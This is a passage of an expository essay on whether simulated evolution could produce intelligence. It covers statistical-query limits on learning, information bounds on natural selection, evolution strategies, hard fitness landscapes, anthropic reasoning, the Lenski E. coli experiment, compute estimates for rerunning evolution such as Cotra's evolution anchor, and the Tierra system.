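### When gradient learning has the same limit

Gradient learning also usually works with averages. It calculates the slope of the error for each example in a batch and follows the average. If the batch is large and the arithmetic is imprecise, the average slope contains no more information than a statistical query, so gradient learning cannot feasibly learn long parities.

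*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proved, however, that a suitably built network trained on one example at a time can learn anything that an efficient program can learn from examples, including parity. The slopes from one example can reveal that example, which the network stores in its parameters and uses in its calculations.

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether gradient learning can escape the limit depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ in the gradients. It can escape if b is below 1/(8ρ) and cannot if b is well above log(n)/ρ². Between these sizes, the answer is unknown. With a rounding error of 0.001, for example, gradient learning can escape the limit with batches of fewer than 125 examples, but not with batches of many millions.

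The networks that escape this limit are very unlike ordinary ones. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) calls their design "sufficiently contrived", because they have to implement a general-purpose computer that solves the equations. For ordinary fully connected networks with random starting values, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* cites a conjecture that the number of training steps grows as dᵏ⁻¹, which is again impractical for long lists. Gradient learning is therefore more powerful than evolution in principle, though these theorems assume a fixed function to learn. In practice, parity gives little reason to expect the two to differ in what they can learn, and they are more likely to differ in speed.

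### How much selection can learn in a generation

The physicist David MacKay calculated the speed of selection in a model close to the ten-bit example. Each genome is a string of G bits, its fitness is the number of correct bits, and the better half of the offspring survive. Once well over half of the population's bits are correct, reproduction without sex gains at most about one correct bit per generation. With sex, where a child takes each bit at random from one of two parents, the gain is on the order of √G bits per generation. MacKay's calculation belongs to a line of work that treats selection as a way of acquiring information about the environment. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* traces this work back to Motoo Kimura.

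Sex helps because it maintains the variation that selection needs. Among random strings of 10,000 bits, the number of right bits has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half survives, the survivors average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, or 40 more right bits. Mixing their genomes restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain nearly as much, and the population gets almost every bit right within a few hundred generations. Without mixing, all new variation comes from mutation. Once 90% of the bits are right, nine mutations in ten are harmful, and getting the rest right takes thousands of generations.

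This model assumes a fixed target and bits that contribute independently. If one bit's contribution depends on other bits, mixing can break up good combinations.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They measure information by comparing evolution under selection with the same process without selection. If selection fixes n letters of DNA that would otherwise be random, it has accumulated 2n bits, because each letter has four possible values. In one generation, the information in a population of N individuals can grow by at most k × N × C. The factor k is 1 without sex and 2 if selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies:

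C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g,

where x_g is the share of genotype g in the population and w_g is its fitness relative to the average. If the better half leaves all the offspring, w is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, so C = ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1. A population of a thousand could then gain at most a thousand bits per generation without sex.

Strong selection falls far short of this limit. Suppose one individual in a hundred has a new gene variant and only that individual reproduces. The variant takes over in one generation and the population gains log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, where the bound would allow 664. Weak selection on many genes is far more efficient. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each. Every gene had two variants, and the better one raised fitness by 1%. The population maintained 88 bits with C at only 0.0012 per generation, although each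 gene held less than a tenth of a bit. Earlier calculations by Kimura and Worden gave much stricter limits because they ignored chance.

Hledík and colleagues' simulated populations maintained less information without recombination than with it, with the same amount of selection. They cite a proof by Watkins that populations without recombination cannot maintain more than on the order of ln(N)/μ bits, where N is the population size and μ is the mutation rate, however strong selection is. For a thousand strings with a mutation rate of one in a thousand, that is about 7,000 bits.

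An evolutionary algorithm usually spends most of its computing time testing candidates. If it keeps the better half, it can gain at most one bit of information per test without sexual recombination and two bits with it. This makes precise Turing's remark that rewards and punishments alone can convey only a limited amount of information. Backpropagation, by contrast, computes a slope for every parameter, although the information in these slopes may overlap too much to count each one separately.

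The bound also holds for evolution without a fixed target, because it allows relative fitness to depend on the other organisms present and to change over time. If selection keeps reversing direction, the population still undergoes selection but does not accumulate the information. But a count of bits does not distinguish a new organ from small adjustments to an old one, so the bound limits the speed of open-ended evolution without showing whether it will happen.

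### Estimating a slope from scores alone

Evolution strategies use tests more efficiently than a simple choice between parent and child, and they are the form of evolutionary search closest to gradient learning. Let F(θ) be the score of a network with n parameters, written together as θ. The program draws a list ε of n random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then tests the network at θ + σε, where σ is a small constant. It tries to raise the average score of such tests,

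J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)] = ∫ F(z) p(z) dz,

where z is the point tested and p is a bell-shaped probability density centred on θ. Moving θ changes p but leaves F alone. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(z)(z − θ)/σ², and z − θ equals σε, so

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε].

The program can therefore estimate the slope by multiplying each random perturbation by its score and averaging the results. It never needs the slope of F, so F can even have sudden jumps. To reduce noise, programs often test each perturbation in both directions and use ε × [F(θ + σε) − F(θ − σε)]/(2σ).

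Each pair of tests measures the slope in only one random direction, which makes the estimate noisy. If F is linear near θ with slope g, the estimate from one pair is (g·ε)ε. This is correct on average, but with n parameters its mean squared error is (n + 1) times the squared length of g. Averaging m pairs divides that error by m. With ten parameters, 11 pairs bring the typical error down to the size of the slope. With a million parameters, this takes about a million pairs, and after 100 pairs the typical error is still about 100 times as large as the slope. Many computers can share the tests, but the total work stays the same.

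A program can also take many small steps with poor estimates instead of waiting for a good one. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny analysed methods of this kind and found that they usually need at most about n times as many steps as gradient learning on smooth, bowl-shaped problems. A short calculation shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the score curves downwards with the same strength L in every direction. A step of size η along the estimate from one pair raises the score on average by

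η|g|² − ½Lη²(n + 2)|g|².

The first term is the benefit of moving uphill, and the second is the loss from overshooting and from random movement in other directions. The best step size is 1/(L(n + 2)), and the gain is n + 2 times smaller than with the exact slope, where the best step size is 1/L.

Evolutionary search needs far fewer steps if only a few directions matter. Suppose the score depends on d directions and is flat in all the others. Random movement in the flat directions doesn't change the score, so n + 2 becomes d + 2 in the formula. A network with a million parameters but only 100 directions that matter would need about 102 times as many steps as gradient learning, rather than a million times as many. Estimates based on the number of parameters can therefore be far too high, and only experiments can show by how much for real networks.

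The error calculation concerns a single step, so it still holds if the score changes between steps, but the comparison of total steps assumes a fixed problem. Neither applies directly to a world like Tierra, which has no overall score for a program to estimate.

### Peaks that no population reaches in time

*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) showed that a population may not quickly reach a nearby fitness peak (a genome that no single mutation can improve), even if the fitness of every genome stays fixed. Biologists have usually assumed that populations will at least reach such a peak quickly.

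Reaching a nearby fitness peak can require a detour. Suppose the fitness of a three-bit genome rises along the path 000, 001, 011, 111, 110, and the other three genomes have the lowest fitness. The peak, 110, is only two bits away from the start, but both direct routes go through low-fitness genomes, so a population that changes one bit at a time needs four steps. With eight bits, the longest path of this kind has 98 steps, and its length roughly doubles with each extra bit. At 100 bits, the path is so long that a population could improve with every step and still never reach the peak.

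A mutation that changed two bits at once would solve the three-bit case. But on Kaznatcheev's hardest landscapes, no evolutionary process can reach even a local peak in polynomial time, regardless of how it mutates or selects. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares this to turning the mountain into a maze. The general result assumes that no efficient method exists for finding local peaks in all such problems, which is widely believed in complexity theory but unproven. If the assumption is true, it also limits gradient learning and human designers, so hard landscapes are not a reason to choose learning over evolution.

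Kaznatcheev argues that hard landscapes allow open-ended evolution in a finite world with fixed fitnesses, because the population can keep improving indefinitely. But this improvement doesn't have to produce new kinds of organism or greater complexity, and could forever remain what Taylor classifies as exploratory. Hard landscapes also don't explain well why simulations stop producing anything new, since a population on such a landscape still has improvements to find.

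How common hard landscapes are in nature is an open empirical question. Kaznatcheev proposes candidates ranging from single genes to organisms that learn. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) suggests building landscapes from many small rules, each scoring a few genes together, which can represent both easy and hard cases.

### Undecidability and the growth of complexity

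Santiago Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2018) asked what a system needs for its complexity to keep growing, without assuming a fixed target. They treat evolution as a program that computes each state from the one before. Given the program and its starting state, the number t is enough to specify the state at step t, and writing that number takes about 20 bits for a million steps and 30 for a billion. A deterministic system therefore gains very little complexity however long it runs, on the simplest measure of complexity, the length of the shortest description.

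Hernández-Orozco and colleagues used other measures of complexity, including sophistication and a version of logical depth. They proved that if an algorithm can predict when a system will reach its adapted states, the complexity of those states can keep growing steadily only at an extremely slow rate. A system with strong open-ended evolution must therefore be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every such question about its future.

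Undecidability is necessary for this kind of growth but not sufficient. Ordinary programming languages have it if memory is unlimited, so a world of self-copying programs can meet the condition without evolving anything interesting. No real computer strictly meets it, because a deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually repeat a state, and an observer with enough time could work out everything it will do. The theorem rules out some idealised systems, but it doesn't show how to keep a simulation from stalling.

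## What natural evolution shows, and the computing needed to repeat it

Theorems about selection set limits on what a population can reach, but they cannot be used to prove that selection will ever produce a brain. On Earth it did, and several writers have taken this as encouragement for building artificial intelligence. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that animals show intelligence is possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued from two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

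### Two versions of the evolutionary argument

Shulman and Bostrom split this reasoning into two arguments. Both assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, which means roughly that it would evolve on most planets with life.

According to the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success suggests that workable designs for a mind are not too rare to find. If a blind process found one, engineers should not find the task extremely difficult, whatever method they use. But this inference needs separate evidence that engineers are good at coming up with new ideas. Anyone confident enough of that does not need evolution as evidence, because such engineers could solve even problems that a blind search cannot.

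The narrower argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the selection that produced human brains, so engineers could get a similar result by running evolutionary algorithms. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that this amount of computing is not well within reach, although *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* notes that some proponents think it is.

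### The observation selection effect

Both arguments fail if human intelligence was a fluke. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In a large enough universe, it would still evolve on a few planets, and everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve would live on one of them. They would see that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, just as they would if it evolved on nearly every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where observers evolved.

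Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers in some reference class, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses under which many observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of the people created estimates the probability that the coin landed heads, first without knowing her room number and then after learning that it is 10 or lower.

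| Assumption | Before she knows her room | After she learns it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | heads and tails equally likely | heads 100 times as likely |
| SSA with SIA | tails 100 times as likely | heads and tails equally likely |

Under SSA, she initially considers heads and tails equally likely. Her low room number then favours heads, because only 1% of the people in the tails case have a low number. Under SIA, she initially considers tails more likely because it has more people, and her low room number exactly cancels that difference.

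SIA strongly supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, and SIA raises the odds of that hypothesis by the same factor. Even if all other evidence favoured the hypothesis that intelligence was a fluke by a trillion trillion to one, easy evolution would still be favoured by 10⁹⁷⁶ to one. However, SIA does not favour the very easiest evolution, because if intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would arise, like ours, on a planet 4.5 billion years old.

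Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence may seem objectionable. SIA similarly implies that anyone who assigns even a small probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist.

Under SSA alone, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. But observers can still learn from any trait that intelligence did not require. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of comparable inhabited planets or on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. Abilities that evolved outside the human line and the timing of the major steps in evolution can both be used as evidence in this way.

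### Intelligence outside the human line

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless remember, communicate visually and use tools, and they have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

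Human existence did not require clever octopuses or crows, so the selection effect does not explain them. They are evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to complex learning and tool use without extraordinary luck. Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may also evolve fairly easily; the step from crow or chimpanzee intelligence to human intelligence may be the hard one; or the wormlike ancestor may have had a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend, in which case the luck came before the lineages split.

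Evolving a trait can look easier than it was when separate lines of animals inherited the same starting parts. Eyes developed in many lines, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Nerve cells may be an equally important shared inheritance of octopuses and humans. Shulman and Bostrom write that nervous systems evolved only once. Some biologists now dispute this, because comb jelly genes suggest that these animals may have evolved nerve cells separately. If they did, the evolution of nerve cells is less likely to have been a fluke.

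It is also uncertain how far animal intelligence could develop. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their methods do not extend easily to other tasks, and an octopus's brain might have a similar limit. The absence of a second human-level species is only weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because humans became the dominant tool-users and drove many species extinct. The first such species on any planet may do the same.

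### The timing of hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a civilisation on Earth, which will stay habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total. Biologists cannot directly estimate how long this usually takes, and the typical time could be anything from millions of years to far longer than the age of the universe. If it were much shorter than 4 billion years, most civilisations would appear earlier than ours did. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the lifetime of a planet. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer than that, so most Earth-like planets never produce a civilisation.

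The same reasoning limits how many lucky events there can have been. A "hard step" is an event whose average waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compares hard steps to locks that a person must pick, all within one hour, although some take ten or a hundred hours on average. Most attempts fail, and in the rare ones that succeed, all the hard locks take about the same time, because only quick picks fit into the hour. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

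The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete them within a habitable period T, the share that have done so by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. Earth has 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so its t/T is 0.8.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
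| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Hanson calculated the 21% figure for seven hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom infer that luck cannot have sped up evolution at hundreds of separate points, and that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. If there were seven hard steps and human intelligence was the last, the chance that any of the other six occurred in that period is below 1%.

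But this method limits only the number of hard steps. A single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would leave almost the same timing as a step with a chance of one in ten. The model would also miss dead ends. Suppose most planets quickly evolve a kind of nervous system that can't develop into a human-level one, and the animals that have it leave no room for a better kind. Those planets would fail without affecting the timing on the successful ones.

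*A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life* (Mills et al., 2025) questions whether there were any hard steps. It suggests that environmental changes, such as rising oxygen, may have determined the pace of evolution. It also suggests that a step may look unique because the first success prevented others or because later successes died out.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

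An experiment set up in advance avoids the selection effect. Richard Lenski started the longest such experiment in February 1988, with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* descended from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold and use up the glucose, which takes about 6.6 generations because 2⁶·⁶ is roughly 100. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample they can revive later. The experiment has passed 75,000 generations.

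The frozen samples make it possible to measure progress directly. Researchers revive the ancestor, put it in a flask with its descendants, and compare how fast the two grow. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, reported that after 50,000 generations the descendants grew about 70% faster on average. Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, but the curve had not levelled off. It fitted a power law,

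w = (1 + bt)ᵃ,

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants. A power law has no maximum. A hyperbola, which does have one, fitted worse. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations only, the power law predicted the later measurements well and the hyperbola came out too low. The exponent a is about 0.1, so once the experiment has run for many generations, running it ten times longer raises fitness by only about a quarter.

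Adaptation can therefore continue for tens of thousands of generations even in a flask with one main food and constant conditions. Most of this progress is in growing on the same sugar, which Taylor would class as exploratory novelty. The main exception is one population that began to eat citrate after about 31,000 generations. Citrate is a chemical in the flasks that *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present.

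Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation*, restarted this population from frozen samples of different ages. The later samples were more likely to evolve the ability again, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew bacteria where citrate was almost the only food, which cut the wait for the same ability by a factor of thousands, to as few as 12 generations.

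### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires an estimate of how much computing evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom leave out everything before nervous systems, since engineers already have electrical power and do not need to reinvent cell chemistry. They then ask how much computing it would take to simulate all the world's neurons over a billion years of evolution within one year.

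Insects dominate the count. There are about 10¹⁹ of them, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, the total is 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom add a factor of ten for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. (Humans before agriculture contributed fewer than 10¹⁸.)

The computing needed to simulate one neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. Simple models take about 1,000 FLOP/s, and models that treat groups of neurons together take 100 to 1,000 times less. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and one that also divides the neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more.

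| Quantity | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at one time | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| FLOP/s for each neuron | 1 | 10¹⁰ |
| Speed-up to fit a billion years into one | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Computing speed required, in FLOP/s | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The high end matches their inputs, but the low end appears to be an error, because their inputs give 10³⁴. A speed of 10³¹ FLOP/s would be enough only if each neuron took 0.001 FLOP/s to simulate, a thousandth of what the least demanding model they mention requires.

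The correction strengthens their conclusion. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. They assumed that computers become ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that pace, supercomputers would take about 100 years to reach 10³¹ FLOP/s, 120 years to reach 10³⁴ and almost 190 years to reach 10⁴⁴.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020 while forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI explains that she treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computing is enough to produce general intelligence, and considered six ways to estimate that amount. One counts the computing a single brain does from birth to the age of 32. The evolution anchor, which gives the highest estimate, counts all the computing that nervous systems have done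 since the first neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how she combined her guesses into a weighted average and compared it with the steady growth of available computing.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her inputs. Animals separated from other forms of life about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She takes a nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any time, and she assumes that each one's nervous system does 10,000 FLOP/s. The total is

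10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra's figure is a total amount of computation, whereas Shulman and Bostrom give a speed. Running for a year (about 3 × 10⁷ seconds) at the corrected low end of their range, 10³⁴ FLOP/s, takes 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which nearly matches Cotra's figure. Both estimates imply that the nervous systems alive at any moment do about 10²⁵ FLOP/s in total, although Cotra counts worms and Shulman and Bostrom count mostly insects. With the most detailed neuron model Shulman and Bostrom consider, that total would be ten billion times higher.

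As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computing used to train an AI system was Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a language model from xAI. On Cotra's numbers, the world's nervous systems do that much computing in 50 seconds. Later systems may have used more, but a training run a hundred times as large would still correspond to less than an hour and a half of evolution.

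The evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the estimate for Grok 4. Rented AI chips offer roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar today, so the full amount would cost about 10²³ dollars, or about a billion times the world's annual economic output. Repeating evolution neuron by neuron is therefore impractical.

### The cost of simulating an environment

Cotra's figure covers brains but not the world they live in. In their 2023 draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the criticisms and estimated their size where they could. One critic, Jennifer Lin, pointed out that a rerun of evolution would also need a complex environment and simulated bodies to connect the brains to it. She thought these might take up a significant part of the total computing but did not say how much.

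Sempere raised the same problem and suggested two reference points. The computer recommended for playing Minecraft can do about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and the machine used for a detailed simulation of the Earth's atmosphere about 4 × 10¹³. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running these machines for a billion years would add 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, at most a few trillionths of the anchor.

However, a Minecraft computer has to draw only one player's surroundings. If every nematode had its own computer, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, tens of millions of times the anchor. A shared environment would take much less computing. Suppose it gets as much as all the brains together, 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so the total only doubles. Spread evenly over the Earth's surface, this gives each ten-metre by ten-metre square about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or four Minecraft computers. That might be enough for a few large animals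 on a landscape, but on Cotra's figures the same square also holds about 200 million worms.

The computing needed depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would copy nature closely, and think an artificial one designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably be more efficient. They also consider using robots in the real world, which would need no simulation. But robots can't live faster than real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

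Nobody has worked out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the question without reaching a useful estimate. They also noticed that assuming a smaller world with fewer animals would undermine the purpose of the anchor, because the estimate would then rest on speculation about what evolution needs rather than on what it used.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that Cotra's upper bound may be vastly too low, since evolution also depended on everything outside the brain. Its estimate covers 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million for other organisms and the environment. At one FLOP per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives 10⁶⁰ FLOP. One FLOP per atom per second is much too low, because programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. But few people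 think a simulation would have to follow every atom.

### A bound from sunlight

Ege Erdil tried to limit the total without deciding which parts of nature matter. Life runs mostly on sunlight, and the Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of it a year. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy that a physical system must use to erase one bit of information. It is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, this is 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so a year of sunlight could pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures. Erdil then reduced this number for four reasons:

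- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
- Only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the energy goes into evolution.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure 100 times as expensive.

Together these reductions divide the total by 10¹⁰ to 10¹³. Erdil settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. His reductions give a range of 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶ for the billion-year total.

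Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of real organisms. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP from the brain's energy use and 2 × 10⁴⁰ from the whole body's, and proposed the lower figure as an upper bound. That bound is less certain than it sounds. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on about 20 watts. At that efficiency, all the sunlight of a billion years could power 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, so a total near 10⁴⁰ requires that less than a millionth of the energy went into computing.

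A computer may also need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge. The energy that reached the Earth therefore limits how much evolution could have computed, but not how much energy a faithful simulation of it would need.

### Corrections for luck and waste

All these figures describe one successful planet. If success was rare, a rerun would probably fail, and engineers would have to run many attempts. Erdil estimated that this could raise the anchor by a factor of up to 10⁶, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. He started from Hanson's model, in which an expanding civilisation arises on about one planet in 10²⁰. The correction is far smaller than 10²⁰ because many short attempts in parallel are worth much less than one long attempt, so a longer run could replace most of the extra planets.

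Erdil also gave a reason not to make a correction. In Hanson's model, hard steps are evenly spaced on average, which would put the most recent one about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed in the last 10 million years, evolution produced them without a hard step. But this argument holds only if engineers could supply everything that evolved earlier, including a nervous system that can support intelligence.

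Leaving out the waste in natural evolution reduces the estimate, possibly by much more. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much selection drives other contests, such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Harmful mutations also keep recurring, even after selection has removed them many times. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, set tests that become gradually harder, and change the conditions when a population stops improving. The citrate experiments show that choosing better conditions can save thousands of generations, at least for one simple ability.

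Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the total saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Given their corrected range, a saving of 5 orders would leave a requirement as high as 10³⁹ FLOP/s, while a saving of 25 could reduce it to 10⁹, less than an ordinary phone can do. This range is too wide to show whether an efficient version of evolution is feasible, though they doubted that the savings would be large enough.

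### Whether evolution's computing predicts what research needs

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the biological anchors completely. He argues that evolution and human researchers search so differently that we can learn nothing useful about one from the resources the other used. People can understand why a design works, and he thinks progress comes from new ideas that nobody can predict from the computing behind earlier ones.

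Ahuja and Schmidt report a reply from Carl Shulman and others, who argue that progress in AI software has depended mostly on hardware, because faster machines let researchers try more ideas. They also argue that researchers find the best methods for a given amount of computing fairly soon after it becomes available. If so, estimates of computing still help to predict progress, even when that progress comes from new ideas.

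Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, and another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, would reduce this to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. People who use the anchor as an upper bound need to claim only that if blind selection succeeded with 10⁴¹ FLOP, intelligent researchers should not need more. Yudkowsky's objection does little to weaken this claim, but the estimate also leaves out the computing needed to simulate the environment, which does weaken it. An upper bound so far beyond any real training run is also almost no help in estimating how much computing a better method would take.

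### The missing recipe

Every estimate from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP assumes that someone already has a program in which evolution works, and covers only the computing needed to run it. Cotra explicitly makes a similar assumption in her forecast, that researchers could combine the algorithms of 2020 with enough computing and data and succeed within a few years of trying. She writes that her model is of little use to anyone who thinks this unlikely.

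More computing helps once a system can use it, and this condition is especially hard to meet in simulated evolution. Bedau and colleagues found no settings of Echo that produced unbounded activity, and a faster computer would only have brought each run to its plateau sooner. Ackley's test of adding memory or space to a stalled run is meant to check whether the system can use more computing.

A recipe would also have to specify what can evolve. Lin notes that evolution seems to have searched a much larger range of brain designs than the AI methods of 2020 allow, and that nobody knows how to describe this range. Brains have complicated feedback connections, and their structure changes during an animal's life. She suggests estimating how much computing it would take to search all such designs, but neither she nor Ahuja and Schmidt could produce an estimate.

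Some of what made evolution work may be older than the first neurons. The computer scientist Eric Baum argues that the organisation of the genome is a valuable product of evolution, because it determines which changes a mutation can make. Shulman and Bostrom mention his view but start their estimate of the computing needed with nervous systems. If Baum is right, engineers who start there must either design an equally good genetic code for brains or evolve one, and no estimate based on neurons includes the computing needed to evolve it.

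## Experiments with self-replicating programs and simulated creatures

People have been trying to produce open-ended evolution since the first electronic computers. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli filled a row of 512 memory positions at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with positive and negative whole numbers. At each step, a number copied itself as many places away as its own value, so a 3 put a copy three places along. Other rules determined what happened when two copies landed in the same place. Groups of numbers appeared that could spread only together, and some of them had parasites. Often, though, one pattern filled the whole row and evolution more or less stopped. Taylor notes that by 1963 Barricelli wanted to add "toy bricks" to the environment so that his organisms could evolve more interesting behaviour.

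### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a system in which digital organisms evolve in a programming language. Ray started it with one hand-written, self-copying program, skipping the origin of life, and hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion.

Tierra's world is a block of computer memory, which Ray calls the soup, with room for 60,000 instructions. Each organism is a program that occupies a stretch of the soup and has its own simulated processor. The processors take turns, each running a few instructions at a time. An organism can read and run any code in the soup, but it can write only to its own stretch and to a second one it has reserved for a child.

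Almost any random change to machine code for a real computer breaks the program. Ray borrowed two ideas from cells to reduce this problem. His language has only 32 instructions, close to the size of the genetic code, and none of them contains a number. A jump instruction gives a short pattern, or template, such as 0001, instead of an address, and the processor continues from the nearest place with the opposite pattern, 1110. Molecules in a cell find each other in a similar way, by fitting their shapes together.

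The first organism, the ancestor, has 80 instructions and reproduces in four steps:

1. It finds the templates that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a stretch of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, which copies the program one instruction at a time.
4. It divides. The child gets its own processor, and the parent goes back to step 2.

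Mutations have three sources. A random bit in the soup flips about once every 10,000 instructions executed. Copying also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's children have a copying error. Finally, instructions occasionally give the wrong result, for example by adding two instead of one.

When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts killing organisms. Newborns join the back of its queue and it kills the one at the front, so most die of old age, but an organism moves forward in the queue when its instructions cause errors. Ray set no task beyond this, but his choice of turn length still partly determined what selection favours. If every organism gets equally long turns, short programs reproduce sooner, so he had to give longer programs longer turns to remove that advantage.

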